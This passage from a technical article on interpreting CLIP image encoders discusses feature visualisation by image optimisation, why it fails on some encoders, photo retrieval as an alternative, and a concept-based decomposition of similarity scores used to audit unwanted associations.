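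q = (r_opt − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

is 1 if the encoder processes the optimised image like a photo of the subject, and 0 if it processes it like a photo of something else. With similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, in that order, q would be 0.25. A low value in the middle layers and a high one at the output would suggest that the image reaches the right embedding by an unusual route.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a stronger claim than the comparison alone supports. An optimised image can take a partly different path through the network and still share the features that matter with a natural image, just as a line drawing of a cat differs from a photo but shares its main features. They also prove that the method can't be guaranteed to work on a network about which nothing else is known. It may still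 work often, and they call it a useful tool.

### Encoders on which the search fails

Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason. The choice between a vision transformer and another design doesn't seem to explain the failures, because they report that other designs work about as well as the three vision transformer encoders they used for their main results.

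A bad picture could mean that the encoder hasn't learned the subject or that the optimisation can't find a picture that the encoder scores highly. Two tests help tell these apart. Suppose the subject is soup. If the encoder classifies real photos of soup correctly, it has learned about soup. If it also gives a high score to a good soup picture made with another encoder, a suitable picture exists and the optimisation failed to find it. A technical mistake, such as giving the encoder pixel values on the wrong scale, is also worth ruling out.

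A low score for the other encoder's picture is harder to interpret. The picture may rely on quirks of the encoder that produced it, or the failing encoder may associate "soup" with different features. Image inversion can also help. If the failing encoder can't reproduce a photo of soup from the photo's embedding, the difficulty isn't specific to text.

Comparisons between models can be misleading if the optimisation works better on some than on others. An encoder that yields only blurred shapes will probably have fewer images flagged than one that yields clear bodies, even if both have learned the same associations. This could explain some of the difference in flags between OpenAI's model and the models trained on LAION. Measuring how often people recognise harmless subjects, such as dogs and bicycles, in the images from each encoder would show whether the comparison is fair.

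### Real photos and named concepts

Retrieval finds existing photos that match the phrase instead of optimising an image. A program encodes a large collection of photos and lists those with the highest cosine similarity to the phrase. The results can't contain artefacts of an image prior, and adversarial patterns are unlikely in ordinary photos. The results of Borowski and colleagues suggest that such photos may also help people more than optimised images do.

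An experimenter could check whether sexual photos in a collection rank higher for "A beautiful landscape" than for "A dull landscape". The comparison is needed because a collection with many sexual photos may return some for any phrase. Retrieval can only find what the collection contains, though, and if the top photo is of soup on a wooden table, its rank doesn't show whether the table raised its score. The experimenter could test that by covering the table and scoring the photo again.

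Another alternative expresses the score as a sum of contributions from named concepts. In the method of Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, a table A has one column for each of several thousand concepts, such as "has feathers". Multiplying an embedding by A gives its activation for every concept. With v as the image's embedding and t as the text's, the new score is

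(vA) · (tA) = Σⱼ (vA)ⱼ (tA)ⱼ

Each term is one concept's contribution. For example, if the activation for "feathers" is 0.3 in the image and 0.4 in the text, that concept adds 0.12.

The columns start as CLIP's text embeddings of the concept names. Training then adjusts them with a loss that has two parts:

loss = L_match + λ · L_recon

The first part keeps each column close to its concept's original embedding, and the second keeps the new scores close to CLIP's. On ImageNet-100, a test with 100 classes, the method's accuracy was 0.682, compared with 0.693 for CLIP and 0.389 for SpLiCE, an older method that describes each embedding with a small number of concepts. These figures combine accuracy on classes used in training and on new ones. With all 1000 ImageNet classes, the method's accuracy was 0.481 and CLIP's was 0.530, a wider gap than on ImageNet-100.

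Ozdemir and colleagues found a trade-off between fidelity and readability. Raising λ brought accuracy closer to CLIP's, but in their examples a value of 100 introduced concepts unrelated to the image, while a value of 1 gave relevant ones. Text inversion has a similar trade-off, since the images with the highest scores often look the least natural. The researchers call their explanations faithful by construction. The explanations are faithful to the new score, but they describe the original CLIP only to the extent that the two scores agree.

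The method also tests only the concepts on its list. Ozdemir and colleagues took theirs from earlier work in which GPT-3 generated concepts from class names, so a list for landscapes would probably contain "trees" and "sky" but not "nudity". An auditor would have to suspect a link between landscapes and nudity and add the word. Optimising an image requires no such list, so the result can suggest a link that nobody suspected. The auditor can then add that concept to the list and test the link on photos.
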